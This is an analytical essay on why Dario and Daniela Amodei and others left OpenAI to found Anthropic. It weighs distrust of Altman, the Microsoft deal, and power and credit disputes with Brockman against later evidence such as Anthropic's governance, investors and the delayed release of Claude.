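Amodei had a commercial interest in saying this in 2026, because a founding story in which honest people left dishonest ones is very good for a company that sells itself as trustworthy. He told Chang that Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, which care about trust, and that the trustworthy AI companies should jointly press the untrustworthy ones to adopt the same standards. The earlier private records show that he didn't invent the distrust for Bloomberg, but they don't show that it mattered as much to his decision as he now says.

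### Altman's replies

Altman has said little about the particular stories beyond disputing a detail or not remembering the event.

Altman gave a longer and more general answer in April 2026, in a blog post responding to The New Yorker's article and to an attack a few days after it appeared, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse", which he said had caused great pain for him and for OpenAI. He admitted that he had handled himself badly in the conflict with the earlier board, and described himself as "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". He wrote that he often had to arbitrate disagreements between "well-meaning people I cared about", and apologized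 to people he had hurt. In the passages TheWrap quotes, he doesn't mention the Amodeis or admit that he lied to anyone.

Conflict aversion explains the two promises in 2018 fairly well. Amodei didn't want Brockman and Sutskever in charge, those two may have wanted some protection of their own, and Altman could avoid an argument by reassuring everyone separately. Farrow, who spent about a year on the story, told WNYC Studios that he leans towards a similar view, seeing Altman as more of a people pleaser than a schemer. Conflict aversion explains the 2020 confrontation less well, because Altman started it, though it might explain why he backed down so quickly.

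For someone in Amodei's position, however, Altman's motive may not have mattered much. If Altman were to promise to hold back a dangerous model and then let Microsoft sell it, the result would be the same whether he had been scheming or had just wanted to avoid conflict.

In May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman also answered questions under oath about his honesty. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that when asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not.

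*Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports more of the exchange, in which Altman denied telling lies to advance his business interests. He said he didn't think he had misled people he did business with, and when Molo asked whether they thought he had, he said he couldn't answer for other people. He agreed that he had heard people call him a liar. Molo then took him through the accusations one at a time, including those of Dario and Daniela Amodei. DW (2026) reported that Molo also cited testimony from seven former OpenAI officials that Altman wasn't trustworthy.

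Seven is a lot of former colleagues, but Molo's job was to make the jury distrust Altman, so he had good reason to leave out anyone who trusted him. Altman's own answers don't help either side much, because a sworn statement that he believes himself trustworthy is almost impossible to disprove and doesn't address what he said in that conference room.

When Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot, Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak", Goldman reported. Each chief executive now publicly doubts the other's honesty, as one would expect of bitter competitors regardless of what happened in 2020.

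### Whether distrust was separate from safety

Amodei presented distrust to Chang as different from the disagreements over safety, and some evidence supports him. The promises of 2018 were about who would run OpenAI, and the confrontation in 2020 was about loyalty. Someone with no opinion about AI safety could have resented both. Clark's success in keeping GPT-3 away from West also suggests that, at least sometimes, people at OpenAI could disagree about risk and keep working together.

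But the two reasons are closely connected, because OpenAI's safety promises were reliable only if the people in charge could be trusted. At an ordinary company, Amodei might have put up with the annoyance of an unreliable chief executive for the sake of interesting work, but he thought the same fault could be catastrophic at a company trying to build AGI. So even if he left because he distrusted Altman, his beliefs about AI would largely explain why he found that distrust unbearable.

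Amodei's terms for staying also suggest that safety and distrust of Altman were both on his mind. According to Roose, he asked for the safety team to have the power to block new products, while the Journal reports that he insisted on reporting directly to the board. Either arrangement would have given him a way to protect safety that didn't depend on Altman's word. If he had objected only to particular policies, he could have asked for different ones, such as a slower release of GPT-3. He wouldn't have offered terms at all if he had found Altman impossible to work with under any conditions. The terms may have been partly a bluff, though, because 龙 writes that Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. They would also have made Amodei much more powerful.

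In a 2019 email, Amodei told colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure might well override it, according to 量子位. He later made a version of the same complaint in his memo about market companies. At least some of his pessimism was about OpenAI's incentives and would have applied even under a completely honest chief executive.

The disagreements could also have caused the distrust. People who keep losing arguments to the same person often start to suspect that he is being dishonest, and someone who writes down every apparent deception will notice more of them. Amodei's notes are good evidence of what he believed at the time but weaker evidence that Altman set out to deceive him, especially over something like the customer list, where a mistake would have looked the same.

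The case is also much stronger for the Amodeis than for the others who left. The siblings witnessed the events of 2020 themselves, and the notes are Dario's. There is no comparable record from Kaplan, Brown, McCandlish or Olah, and Paul Christiano explained his departure without complaining about Altman. The other founders had worked under the siblings and trusted them, so they could have come to distrust Altman mostly because of what the two told them.

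## The explanation from power, credit and personal conflict

In late 2020, Altman asked Amodei to stay, and Amodei told him he couldn't work with Greg Brockman. Amodei's quarrel with Brockman was older than his quarrel with Altman and may have been the main reason for the split. On this view, the Amodeis and Brockman had fought for about three years over who would run OpenAI's most important research and who would get credit for it, and the Amodeis left because they couldn't win outright.

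Most of the evidence comes from Hagey and Jin's 2026 Journal report, republished in To Vima. They list "jockeying over more classic corporate issues such as power and credit" among the reasons for leaving. Everything credited to Hagey below comes from that report, not from *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. She and Jin describe several of Brockman's private reactions, so he or someone who knows him well probably talked to them.

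This explanation does well because there was a fight about Brockman's role or Amodei's standing in nearly every year from 2017 to 2020, and Amodei's terms for staying were about the same two things. The other explanations struggle because he had mostly gotten his way on scaling, stayed for seventeen months after the Microsoft deal, and accepted a promotion under Altman after he had begun to doubt him.

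### From friends to rivals

Brockman and Daniela Amodei met at Stripe, a payments company. He often visited the San Francisco house that she shared with her brother Dario and Holden Karnofsky, her future husband. In 2015 Brockman tried to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team but failed. Dario joined in mid-2016, and the two men stayed up late together training AI agents to play video games. Brockman later recruited Daniela too.

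Brockman, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had disagreed at the house in early 2016 about whom to tell about AI. Brockman argued that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers should inform all 300 million Americans. Karnofsky and Amodei doubted that they should broadcast the most bullish predictions, and Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. Brockman took this to mean that they wanted to keep the public in the dark. Hagey and Jin report that years later he came to see the conversation as an example of the basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. One evening's argument is weak evidence for that view, especially as Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public voices on AI's effects.

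The layoffs of 2017 did more damage. Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that five to ten people lost their jobs at Musk's insistence, and that this had a "significantly negative" effect on morale and made recruiting harder (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). The Journal's figure of 10 to 20 percent of 60 staff comes to between six and twelve people, so the two accounts nearly agree. They also agree that the pressure came from Musk, which makes it a little unfair that staff lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. One of the people who lost their jobs later co-founded Anthropic.

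### Who could work on the language models

The worst early fight was probably in 2018. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the new research. Dario Amodei, then research director, strongly opposed his involvement. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei to let Brockman take part.

Daniela Amodei and Radford ran the language project together, and she refused to let Brockman onto it. Altman looked for a compromise, but she offered to give up her role rather than accept Brockman. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way. At a staff meeting, Dario listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified and felt that the executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

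In Hagey and Jin's account, the executives were arguing about who could work on what became OpenAI's most valuable project. Nobody in this dispute claimed that Brockman would make the language models less safe. One would expect a split over power to begin roughly this way.

A more sympathetic reading is that Amodei was protecting Radford. A research director should probably protect a brilliant researcher from a collaborator he doesn't want, particularly when the collaborator is a co-founder and so is hard to refuse. But Amodei could have done this quietly. Radford's reaction suggests that he hadn't asked anyone to tell the staff how he felt. Radford also didn't leave with the Amodeis.

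### Obama, the Charter and equal publicity

Amodei told people that Altman underplayed his role at OpenAI. He was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast, although Brockman had contributed less to it than Amodei had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, Brockman said he and Altman were going to see Barack Obama. Amodei was angry that they hadn't already told him.

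Amodei's wish to be in the room looks much more like hurt pride than a concern about policy, because Obama had been out of office for at least a year. Amodei might still have had policy reasons, since he thought governments should hear about AI early.

The two men also give competing accounts of how OpenAI learned the importance of scale. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay arguing that a machine's intelligence depends on its scale, and 龙, summarizing Roose's article in The Atlantic, credits this essay with turning OpenAI towards large language models. According to Lopatto and Lawler, Brockman testified that OpenAI learned how much computing power mattered from its work on the video game Dota 2, and that focusing on the game had been his idea. The accounts could both be true, since several people can reach the same conclusion in the same year. But if each man thought he had helped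 discover the most important fact about AI, they could easily have ended up fighting over the credit.

The best record of how much credit mattered is Altman's email to the board in November 2019 about Amodei's promotion, which Amodei had asked for. Altman told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity treatment as Brockman and Sutskever, and passed on Amodei's promise not to disparage other people's projects.

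Boards don't normally hear how much publicity a vice president will get, and Altman wouldn't have included it unless someone cared a great deal about it. That person was probably Amodei, though Altman could have offered it unprompted to a colleague he knew to be touchy.

### The peer reviews of March 2020

The truce lasted a few months. After Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him, relations among the executives became so tense that he asked them to write reviews of one another.

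Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela Amodei, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it to Altman beforehand, and Altman called it "tough but fair". She answered it point by point. The argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

The meaning of the accusation depends on what the processes were, which Hagey and Jin don't describe. If they were checks on what OpenAI released, a colleague in a hurry might well have called them bureaucracy, and the two were arguing about safety. If they covered hiring or project approvals, the argument was about management. The episode therefore shows how badly the two got on but doesn't establish the reason.

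One problem for the power explanation is that the Amodeis had won most of these fights. They kept Brockman off the language project, and Dario got his promotion and equal publicity. People who keep winning don't usually leave. Perhaps they were tired of having to fight each time, expected to start losing, or wanted something that none of these victories had given them.

### What Amodei asked for in order to stay

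Hagey and Jin say Amodei demanded to report directly to the board. That would have given Altman a head of research he couldn't overrule, which most chief executives would refuse. Amodei could have expected at least one sympathetic listener on the board, his brother-in-law Karnofsky. But Brockman was also on the board, and Amodei refused to work with him, so the demand makes little sense unless Amodei expected Brockman to leave or lose most of his role.

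Sutskever went further in a deposition on 1 October 2025, part of which is in the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. In his 2023 memo against Altman, under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", he had complained that Altman hadn't taken a firm position on Amodei's wishes to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever why he had blamed Altman for something Amodei wanted. Sutskever said that, as he remembered it, he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. When she asked whether the conditions were fair, he said he didn't have "precise enough knowledge" of them, but his overall sense was that they weren't and that Altman "should've rejected them outright".

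This is the most direct sworn evidence that Amodei wanted control of research and Brockman's removal. It deserves some weight, because Sutskever wrote the memo to get Altman fired and had no need to make Amodei look bad in it. But he wasn't neutral. He was chief scientist, so anyone put in charge of all research would probably have ranked above him. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

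Sutskever's memory was also vague. The memo dates from nearly three years after the Amodeis left. In the deposition he gave no date for the conditions, which may or may not be the ones Dario Amodei set when Altman visited him at home. Much of the rest of the memo came from Mira Murati, including the claim that Altman had pitted her against Daniela Amodei. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Nobody asked him how he knew what Dario Amodei wanted, though he presumably saw some of it himself, since he is one of the people named in the heading.

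So Amodei probably wanted much more power over research and wanted Brockman out of his way. It's less certain that he ever formally demanded that Altman fire Brockman. People retelling a story can easily confuse "I can't work with him" with "fire him", and the two may have sounded much the same to Brockman.

Sutskever's complaint also helps explain why the quarrel lasted so long. If Altman neither accepted nor refused Amodei's conditions, Amodei could keep hoping to get them and Brockman could keep believing his own position was safe. A clear refusal might have ended it years earlier, probably with Amodei's resignation.

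Brockman's evidence adds little on this question. The private journal entries quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* are about Musk, and Lopatto and Lawler don't report him discussing Amodei's demands. He described the journal as disorganized notes that sometimes contradicted each other. He had an obvious interest in how the jury saw OpenAI's past, because his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion (Newsday, 2026). The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so its verdict doesn't settle whose version of OpenAI's history is right.

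### A safety reason to want control

If Amodei did want control, that is weaker evidence of ambition than it would be at an ordinary company, because he thought OpenAI might build a technology that could do enormous harm. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to care who is in charge. He might demand to bypass the chief executive out of ambition, or because he thought the chief executive would let something terrible happen, so the demand alone doesn't show which motive he had.

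According to 龙, Amodei considered Brockman power-hungry and reckless. Someone who had talked to Amodei told Roose, in effect, that unless Amodei threw a tantrum, Altman would do something crazy within a day. Colleagues find a man who behaves like this impossible to work with, but he may believe that he alone is preventing a disaster.

Brockman had thought about control in a similar way. One of his journal entries in Big Technology is about whether OpenAI's founders wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". Sutskever testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at power, and that it will be "like choosing between different politicians". Nobody at the top of OpenAI seems to have thought a struggle for control was beneath them or unrelated to safety.

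This reply can excuse almost anything. Any ambitious person who worries about AI can say that the world would be safer with them in charge, and most will sincerely believe it. The reply is a good explanation of Amodei's demand to report to the board, and of the power to block products that, in Roose's account, he wanted for the safety team. It is a weaker explanation of the language project, where the objection to Brockman seems to have been mostly personal. It hardly explains the Obama meeting or the equal publicity, unless one thinks that fame would have helped make AI safer. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* treats the Journal's report as evidence for both motives, which seems right.

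### Selling AGI to the nuclear powers

Amodei and Brockman disagreed over the idea of selling AGI to governments. Their disagreement is a good test of this explanation, because the question clearly mattered for safety.

In autumn 2017 Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. An ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the laboratory could coordinate AI companies, then bring in the US government, and eventually help create something like an international regime for advanced AI. The presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. Amodei asked which ones, and Brockman said the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilize the world order. Hagey and Jin write that Amodei thought the idea was tantamount to treason and considered quitting.

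Farrow and Marantz's investigation in The New Yorker gives a harsher version, in which Brockman talked about playing the powers off against each other, perhaps through a bidding war. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, reporting on that article, identifies the adviser as Page Hedley, who said Brockman's logic seemed to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons, so it might work for AI. Jack Clark called the plan a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which everyone acts sensibly for themselves and all end up worse off. Each government would have to pay because it feared another would.

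Roose's sources blame Sutskever as well as Brockman. According to 龙's summary, the two men thought governments would eventually take AGI away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money to build it. 量子位 adds that the plan began as an international consortium whose members would develop AGI together and share the benefits and risks. Only later, it says, did the plan become a competition for early access.

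OpenAI called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a government that pays for early access to AGI has bought something even if the deal is called a partnership.

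The story also predates the articles of 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher who never belonged to the Anthropic group, said in a 2024 podcast that he had heard of such a bidding war "from multiple people", as Al-Sibai reports in *Puppet Masters*. He wasn't at OpenAI in 2017, so his account is hearsay.

Amodei's thinking is better documented. In December 2017 he emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. According to the Chinese summaries, he wrote that the plan would worsen an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He also asked how OpenAI could claim to serve all of humanity once it was selling access to AGI. These objections would apply no matter who had proposed the plan. They also fit the merge-and-assist clause in the Charter, which OpenAI published four months later, so he was evidently worried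 about races at the time.

Amodei also reacted in much the same way to the merger veto in the 2019 deal that Altman had negotiated, so his outrage wasn't reserved for Brockman's ideas. Clark and Hedley disliked the plan too, but they aren't very independent witnesses, because Clark went on to co-found Anthropic and Hedley was Amodei's own hire.

Rivalry probably became a factor later. Early in 2018, within months of the email, Amodei made Altman promise that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. He and Altman discussed the layoffs as the reason, but he had just heard two colleagues propose auctioning AGI and would hardly have forgotten it. If the plan had been the main reason, though, he should have objected to both men equally, assuming Roose is right that Sutskever helped think of it. By late 2020 he was refusing to work with Brockman, but Hagey and Jin don't report that he refused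 to work with Sutskever. Three years of fights over projects, credit and reviews explain the difference better than the plan does.

So the objection in 2017 was mostly principled, and it gave Amodei a respectable reason to distrust a man he later came to dislike for other reasons too. By 2020 Amodei himself may not have been able to separate the principled objection from his personal dislike.

Some documents could help distinguish safety concerns from personal conflict. Amodei gave the staff numerous reasons for keeping Brockman off the language project, and only one of them is public. If the others included carelessness about risk, the exclusion was partly about safety. Amodei's notes from his years at OpenAI might show how he reacted when a friend proposed something dangerous, or when Brockman proposed something sensible. Colleagues called Amodei's clique "the pandas", and a note in which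 he opposed one of its members on safety grounds would be more useful than another interview.

Amodei's terms for staying could also have been a test of his motives. Altman could have offered to give someone else the power to block products, while Brockman kept his job and Amodei still reported to Altman. If Amodei had refused, it would be hard to believe that he mainly wanted safety. There is no sign that Altman made this offer.

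In 2023 Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. He testified that his lawyers have a copy, and Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they had never received it. Sutskever had little reason to share Amodei's grudges, so if he accused Brockman of the same faults, Amodei's refusal to work with Brockman would look much less personal.

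## What the leavers' conduct before and after suggests

It is easier to establish what the leavers did than why they did it. Amodei may misremember how he felt about the Microsoft deal, but he certainly stayed at OpenAI for seventeen months after it. So for each of the four explanations, we can ask how surprising each act would be if that explanation were the main one.

In the rough answers below, "fits badly" means that the act needs an extra explanation, and often there is a plausible one. Acts from 2022 onwards deserve less weight than earlier ones, because people's aims change and a company with competitors and investors can't always do what its founders intended.

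| What they did | Separate vision | Microsoft and commerce | Distrust of Altman | Power and credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei stayed after the 2019 deal and took a promotion | Fits | Fits badly | Fits badly | Fits |
| He led GPT-3, using Microsoft's computers | Fits | Fits badly | Neutral | Fits |
| He and others reportedly asked the board to remove Altman | Fits badly | Neutral | Fits | Fits |
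| The founders gave a trust the power to choose directors | Neutral | Fits | Fits | Fits badly |
| They held back Claude in 2022 | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Fits badly |
| They took Google's and Amazon's money | Neutral | Fits only an objection to Microsoft's terms | Neutral | Neutral |
| They kept most shareholder votes, as a group | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Fits in part |
| Amodei turned down Altman's job in 2023 | Fits | Neutral | Fits badly | Fits badly |

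### Why Amodei stayed until December 2020

The Microsoft deal was probably not enough on its own to drive Amodei out. He didn't leave in the summer or autumn of 2019, soon after he read the merger provision aloud to Altman, even though by Roose's account he was considering a move to DeepMind that year. Instead he took a promotion and led the work on GPT-3.

He also made full use of the computing power that came with the deal. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips as part of its investment, and that Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 on all of them at once, though some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. At the time, people called a model large if it needed a few dozen chips. OpenAI's language models had also helped secure the investment. In April 2019, researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, which swayed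 him just enough for the deal to go through. It's hard to believe that Amodei objected to the investment itself.

But staying doesn't prove he was content. Hardly any start-up could have trained GPT-3 in 2019, so someone who disliked the deal but badly wanted to test scaling had a good reason to stay, use the computers and leave afterwards. By late 2020 his group had a record that investors would back. They also had reason to hurry, because the scaling laws implied that competing would keep getting more expensive. One of them told Hao that "if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock".

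The date of the departures may therefore reflect when leaving became practical more than when the grievance was worst. This weakens the argument from timing, but the timing is still strong evidence against the simplest version of the Microsoft explanation, that the deal alone was enough to make them leave.

More plausibly, the deal did most of its damage in 2020, when OpenAI started selling GPT-3 and then licensed it exclusively to Microsoft. Hao's account supports this. She writes that Altman had made each decision about the deal and about GPT-3's release a foregone conclusion, while the dissenters believed they had a real say until it was too late. If so, the deal was the first instance of a pattern that later recurred.

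The order of events in 2020 also fits this version poorly. Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him early in the year, and the executives wrote bitter reviews of one another in March. OpenAI didn't release the GPT-3 interface until June, and the exclusive licence came in September. The executives may already have been arguing about plans to sell the model, but their relations had broken down before anything was on sale. The deal looks like a contributing cause, because the commercial turn probably didn't create the bad situation but could have made it intolerable.

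### An appeal to the board

The New York Times reported in November 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023) that the scientist who left to form Anthropic, clearly Amodei, had first gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. When that failed, they left, according to three people. Hao gives a milder version, in which several of the group, including Amodei, took their concerns about Altman's behaviour to individual directors.

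If the stronger version is right, it is one of the most revealing things they did. Replacing the chief executive would have been the obvious remedy for people who thought Altman was the problem. It wouldn't have cancelled the contract with Microsoft, and it would have been an indirect way to get a laboratory devoted to a single research bet. Seeking that remedy would also imply that they were prepared to stay at OpenAI under somebody else, even with the Microsoft deal in place.

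Replacing Altman would have suited people who wanted his power as well as people who distrusted him. To tell which motive they had, we would need to know whom they wanted in his place. Choosing an outsider would suggest distrust, while choosing Amodei would suggest that he was ambitious, or at least had great confidence in his own judgment. If they had already approached directors by the time Altman accused them, the report also makes his talk of a coup sound less paranoid.

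### A company that could refuse its shareholders

Anthropic's legal form is useful evidence because the founders chose it so soon after leaving OpenAI. They committed themselves to building advanced AI from the start. According to Willison (2026), the purpose stated in the company's earliest incorporation document, from 2021, was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced the second phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity".

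The leavers made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Daniela Amodei explained why on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022, using the example of a language model that Anthropic thought unsafe. Shareholders of an ordinary company could object that it was giving up money by not selling the model, but Anthropic could do more safety research first and be "quite legally protected".

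This is close to the fear that Hao attributes to OpenAI's safety staff after the Microsoft deal, that OpenAI might be unable to withhold a dangerous model. If Anthropic's founders had that fear, a public benefit corporation was a natural choice.

This legal form is only a partial remedy, however. Daniela Amodei said the law ensured that public benefit would win if it conflicted with profit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the form more modestly, as allowing directors to pursue both. The form also protects a company from its shareholders, but the worry about Microsoft was partly over a licence, and a licence holder can enforce its contract whatever the company's legal form. Amodei also said the founders had chosen the form mainly for its flexibility, including the freedom to sell products later. People who wanted to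 get away from commerce altogether would probably have set up a nonprofit, as Christiano did.

The trust came in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors. People who had worked for a chief executive whose assurances seemed worthless might want such a check, because it doesn't depend on trusting any one person, including Dario Amodei.

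The trust may be a weaker check than it looks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health organization, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Still, most founders give outsiders no such power.

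### Holding back Claude

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but launched it only in March 2023. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Amodei said Anthropic had held it back to avoid setting off an arms race. Anthropic gave a similar explanation at the launch, so the evidence isn't only a recollection from 2026, which would be weak on its own. The company wrote then that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of public release. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

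Hao describes Amodei as wanting, while at OpenAI, to build powerful models quickly and let the world adopt them slowly. Delaying Claude is what one would expect from someone with that view. It fits less well with a strong desire for credit, because the company that released the first really good chatbot quickly became famous.

Anthropic gave up an enormous commercial lead by delaying, but the founders can't have known in 2022 that it would be so valuable. Anthropic was also a small research company with no experience of running a popular product, so waiting was convenient as well as cautious.

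Launching Claude after ChatGPT is much weaker evidence of how the founders felt about selling AI. By then waiting could no longer prevent a race, so they might have launched in 2023 whether they disliked the idea or loved it. Amodei has defended keeping up with competitors by saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

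### Google's and Amazon's terms

Anthropic has taken far more money from Google and Amazon than OpenAI took from Microsoft in 2019. Its founders evidently didn't think that a safety-minded laboratory should refuse investment from a large technology company. They may still have objected to what Microsoft got for its money, so the terms are worth comparing.

Neither Google's nor Amazon's stake came with votes or a board seat. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both partnerships in 2024. Google held a non-voting minority stake with no right to a board seat, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Court documents described in Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* put the stake at 14 percent, capped at 15, and show that Google couldn't send an observer to board meetings. Amazon's first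 $4 billion was in notes convertible into non-voting shares, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent.

Anthropic's defenders often leave out that Microsoft had no board seat or voting rights at OpenAI either, according to a Microsoft executive. Microsoft's influence came from its effective veto over mergers and from being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. Anthropic gave Google and Amazon less power over mergers and cloud supply. It buys computing power from both, and the CMA thought it had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. The regulator also found nothing in Google's supply and funding agreements, such as a consent requirement, that would let Google steer Anthropic's commercial policy.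 Amazon has a right to hear first about any possible change of control so that it can make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. That right lets Amazon try to outbid a partner Anthropic has chosen, but not block the merger.

So the founders seem to have avoided the term that had made Amodei so angry in 2019. Of everything they did later, this best supports the idea that he objected to how OpenAI made its deal rather than to making one.

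There are possible reasons besides principle. Anthropic had two rich companies competing to invest in it, so it could bargain harder than OpenAI could in 2019, and all three companies had reason to avoid terms that would alarm regulators. The public record is also incomplete, because the CMA blacked out parts of both full decisions. Amazon's right to a counteroffer doesn't appear in the published text of the longer decision. The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales were too small for it to intervene.

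Anthropic's deals resemble OpenAI's in two other respects. Amazon has a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services, and Anthropic made a long-term commitment to offer future models to Amazon's cloud customers. Unless the contracts let it refuse, Anthropic could struggle to withhold a dangerous model, the same problem people at OpenAI feared in 2019.

Some of the money also depends on commercial success. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), and Rijo reports that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which left $10 billion available under the agreement, subject to conditions (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic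 After the IPO*). Microsoft had similarly wanted to see revenue from OpenAI before investing again. Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". If the founders left to escape that pressure, they failed. But people often fail to get what they want, so Amodei's position in 2026 is poor evidence of what he hoped for in 2020.

### Keeping control, and refusing OpenAI

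Anthropic's voting rules seem at first to favour the power explanation. The seven founders hold their narrow majority of votes through a single special share. Each can give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share is voted, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

But the founders hold that share together, and their ordinary stakes are about equal. If Dario Amodei had left OpenAI mainly to get more power and credit for himself, he would probably have wanted a bigger stake than people who used to report to him. He also can't get his way by causing a deadlock, because if most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. He does have one extra privilege, since Rijo reports that two charities have given him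 the right to vote their shares. The arrangement looks like it was designed by a group that never wanted outsiders to overrule it. That fits the founders' own account that they wanted to make all the strategic decisions, though an equal split may also have been needed to get six talented friends to join.

In November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about replacing him and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), which cites two people briefed on the matter. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

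Amodei's refusal counts a little against the explanations that Altman was the only obstacle to working at OpenAI and that Amodei wanted above all to run it. The board had just removed Altman, and Amodei could apparently have taken over. But the refusal is weak evidence because the board was losing control of OpenAI, Altman was back within days, and Amodei had a growing company of his own. Microsoft would presumably also have had to approve a merger, under the rights it got in 2019. An offer in January 2021 would have been a far better test.

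### Whether the founders were always willing to accelerate AI

Some critics in the AI safety community draw a harsher conclusion from this record. They think the founders sped up AI both before and after leaving OpenAI, and used safety as a justification. Four of the seven co-wrote the scaling laws paper, which showed every competitor that larger models would keep improving. Hao reports that after GPT-3, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta pressed for larger models. A fundraising document leaked in spring 2023 showed that Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of $1 billion over eighteen months. The critics add that Anthropic's leaders had given early supporters the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. When one outsider asked, Anthropic replied that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state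 of the art.

Amodei replies that the models began as safety research. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he says training on human feedback didn't work on GPT-1, so his team had to scale up to GPT-2 and GPT-3 to test it. A second reply is Olah's 2021 argument that people would build ever larger models almost whatever happened. A third is that going slowly lets unused computing power pile up, which makes later progress more sudden and disruptive. Christiano has since written that this effect seems to have been real.

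The first reply is convincing about GPT-2 but less so about GPT-3, because researchers who need a model that can hold a conversation don't obviously need the largest one that ten thousand chips can train. The claim that large models were inevitable is also doubtful, at least on the timescale that mattered, since Hao found that other companies and investors didn't invest heavily in scaling until after ChatGPT. The critics are therefore right that the founders sped up AI development, probably by more than the founders like to admit.

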